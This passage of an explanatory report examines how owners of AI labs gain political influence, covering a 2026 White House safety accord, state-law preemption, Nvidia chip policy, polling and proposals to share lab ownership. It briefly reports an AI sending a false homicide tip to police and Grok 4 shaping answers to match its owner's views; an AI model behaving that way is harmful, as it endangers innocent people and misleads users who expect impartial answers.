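Musk gave about $290 million to Trump's side in 2024, and in January 2025 he took charge of the Department of Government Efficiency, a task force for cutting federal spending. The donation explains this post better than his role at xAI, which was then a young lab with a small market share. His influence was also brief, as he left in May 2025 and fell out publicly with Trump the next month, though they later reconciled.

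Other investors worked on AI policy more directly. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a White House adviser on AI, and Sacks led the administration's work on it. According to press reports, in March 2026 Trump named Andreessen, Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang to a council of science and technology advisers. All five were rich and prominent before the AI boom, so their appointments are weak evidence of how much influence AI investments add.

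Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Brockman for OpenAI. Their place in the accord came from running a company rather than owning a large stake in one. Pichai owns a very small share of Google, while Masayoshi Son, Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, whose stakes in labs are worth billions of dollars, did not sign. Amodei is the clearest case of someone whose political influence came from a lab, since he was a little-known researcher before he co-founded Anthropic.

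The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that tests whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

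Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements. It has no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The fourth layer, an independent committee, also depends on who chooses the directors. Musk elects all of SpaceX's directors, so he could replace the members of a committee overseeing his own lab. Anthropic's committee would be more independent, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board.

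The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, who wanted legislation, called the accord "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The outcome was closer to what Sacks had asked for two weeks earlier. Amodei had access but got only a promise to consider laws later, so access alone does not decide policy.

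The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes this as the start of a national system in which the leading labs govern themselves and perhaps one another. Supporters can argue that the labs understand the technology best and can change a standard in weeks, while Congress may take years. But outsiders cannot vote on the standards or penalize a company that ignores them.

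The government has kept the power to intervene. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The White House responded that companies had to report such incidents and repair the harm, a process it called "not optional." Earlier in the year, according to press reports, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow some military uses of Claude, and Anthropic had to go to court to contest the label.

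### Whether policy followed the owners

Trump cancelled President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz had given Biden's approach to AI as one reason for supporting Trump. But the Republican platform already promised the repeal when the two men announced their support in July 2024, so they may have backed Trump because he agreed with them.

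The campaign to override state AI laws has had mixed results. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which was much of what Leading the Future's donors wanted. The donors had more success with a sympathetic president who could act alone than with the Senate, where they needed the votes of dozens of members who would face voters. One would expect this pattern if access to Trump mattered, but also if he simply shared their view that regulation would help China catch up.

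A policy reversal after a private meeting would be stronger evidence of influence, and the nearest example involves Nvidia. In April 2025 the administration stopped the company from selling its H20 chip to China. Huang met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia said that sales could resume. In August the government agreed to take 15% of the revenue. Huang probably did change the policy, even though Amodei had publicly opposed selling advanced chips to China. But Huang's bargaining power came from Nvidia's chips, size and tax revenue, not from its shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

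### Public opinion

Owners who hoped to make AI popular have had little success. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would harm society more than it helped. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. In a Pew survey from June 2026, cited by the Los Angeles Times, 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. Voters did not yet rank AI among their most important issues, according to HR NEWS, so the economy and Trump's unpopularity probably influenced the elections more than AI did.

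A lab's owner can influence the model's answers to users, a means of persuasion that other rich people lack. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions about subjects such as the war in Gaza. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from the model's reasoning that its opinions should match its maker's. The company changed the model's instructions. The episode shows that a chatbot could easily spread its owner's views even without an order from the owner, but nobody has measured whether Grok's answers changed any user's mind.

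Researchers have better evidence about X, Musk's social network. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to X's recommended feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the recommended feed became somewhat more conservative in their policy priorities. Users who switched to the chronological feed did not become more liberal, perhaps because they kept following accounts they had found through the recommended one. The experiment covered one feed before Musk endorsed Trump, and a feed is a different product from a chatbot. Still, it shows that the owner of a widely used system can affect political opinion without buying advertisements.

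### What researchers know about the politics of the rich

In 2017 Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies, along with campaign donors and ordinary citizens. They published the results in 2019 as *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. The founders were more liberal than most rich Americans on taxes, help for the poor, social issues and trade, but conservative about regulating business and labour. The researchers found similar differences between computer science and biology students at Stanford, which suggests people who go into technology hold some of these views before they become rich.

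The survey is a weak guide to the views of people who own AI labs. Most respondents were far less wealthy than Musk or Andreessen, and many investors in labs never founded a technology company. It also recorded what respondents said in 2017, before AI regulation was a major issue and before several prominent founders switched to the Republicans. Still, the combination of views the survey found has lasted, as some people who oppose strict regulation of AI now propose to share its profits.

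*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014) compared 1,779 proposed US policy changes between 1981 and 2002 with the views of people at the middle of the income scale and near the top. The government adopted roughly 18% of the changes that about one in five of the better-off supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported. The views of people in the middle made almost no difference once the researchers accounted for the views of the better-off and of interest groups.

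J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that middle-income and high-income people agreed on about 90% of these proposals. On the rest, the high-income group got its way 53% of the time. Both teams studied households near the top tenth of incomes, which are far from rich enough to buy a share of a lab, and neither could separate the influence of the rich from what politicians already wanted.

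Billionaires are hard to survey, so newer work looks at what they do. *Billionaire Politicians* (Daniel Krcmaric, Stephen Nelson and Andrew Roberts, 2023) traced the careers of the world's billionaires and found that more than 11% had held or sought political office, far more commonly in autocracies than in democracies. Owners of American labs have mostly taken advisory posts, which bring access without an election. No study appears to have followed investors before and after they bought into a lab and compared their meetings, appointments and policy successes with those of equally rich people who did not invest in one.

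### Offers to share ownership

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said that on economics he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart", according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). White House officials had been talking to Altman for more than a year about OpenAI donating shares to the government. OpenAI had also suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and could pay its returns to households. By July Altman was proposing that all the leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

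Anthropic and Musk made offers in October that would bypass the government. Anthropic's public benefit fund would hold 5% of the company's shares and would be a limited liability company owned by Anthropic. The fund could give to charities or directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs, but could not pay for lobbying or political donations. Anthropic had not yet explained who would run it. Musk recommended giving shares directly to the public instead. He promised one SpaceX share to every child in America in 2027 but did not explain how.

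The proposals would transfer much more money than voting power:

| Proposal | Approximate value | Likely share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders: half of Anthropic | $750 billion | About 25%, if the government held half of the ordinary voting stock |
| Altman: 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | No say over the board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints |
| Anthropic's fund | $75 billion | Probably none |
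| Musk's gift to 73 million children | $11 billion | About 0.1% of SpaceX, if all the children voted together |

The values are based on Anthropic's offer price, OpenAI's $852 billion valuation and SpaceX's share price when Musk made his promise. Half of Anthropic's ordinary voting stock would carry only a quarter of the votes because of the founders' special share. Anthropic's fund would probably have no votes because Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares, even if it holds them through a subsidiary.

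Defenders of these schemes can point to powers other than votes. A government fund with 5% of OpenAI or Anthropic would own enough to sue if the company neglected its stated purpose, but a child with one share would not. A public owner could also ask questions at annual meetings and publish the answers. People who own shares outright have a claim on AI profits that does not depend on the continued goodwill of founders or politicians. Sanders's proposal could go further if Congress required the public's stake to carry half the votes, which would let the government veto shareholder decisions.

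Critics can answer that the US government already has stronger powers over a lab than any shareholder, and that owning a stake might make it less willing to use them. Each new restriction would lower the value of the public's shares, and households that received a dividend might oppose regulation too. This may be part of why public ownership appeals to the companies.

The dividend would also be small at first. If OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX each gave 5% of their shares, the combined stake would be worth about $206 billion at the listing prices and OpenAI's latest valuation. A fund that paid out 4% of that each year would distribute about $8 billion, or roughly $24 per person in the United States. The companies would need to be perhaps 50 times as valuable for the payment to exceed $1,000, roughly what Alaska's oil fund paid each resident in 2025.
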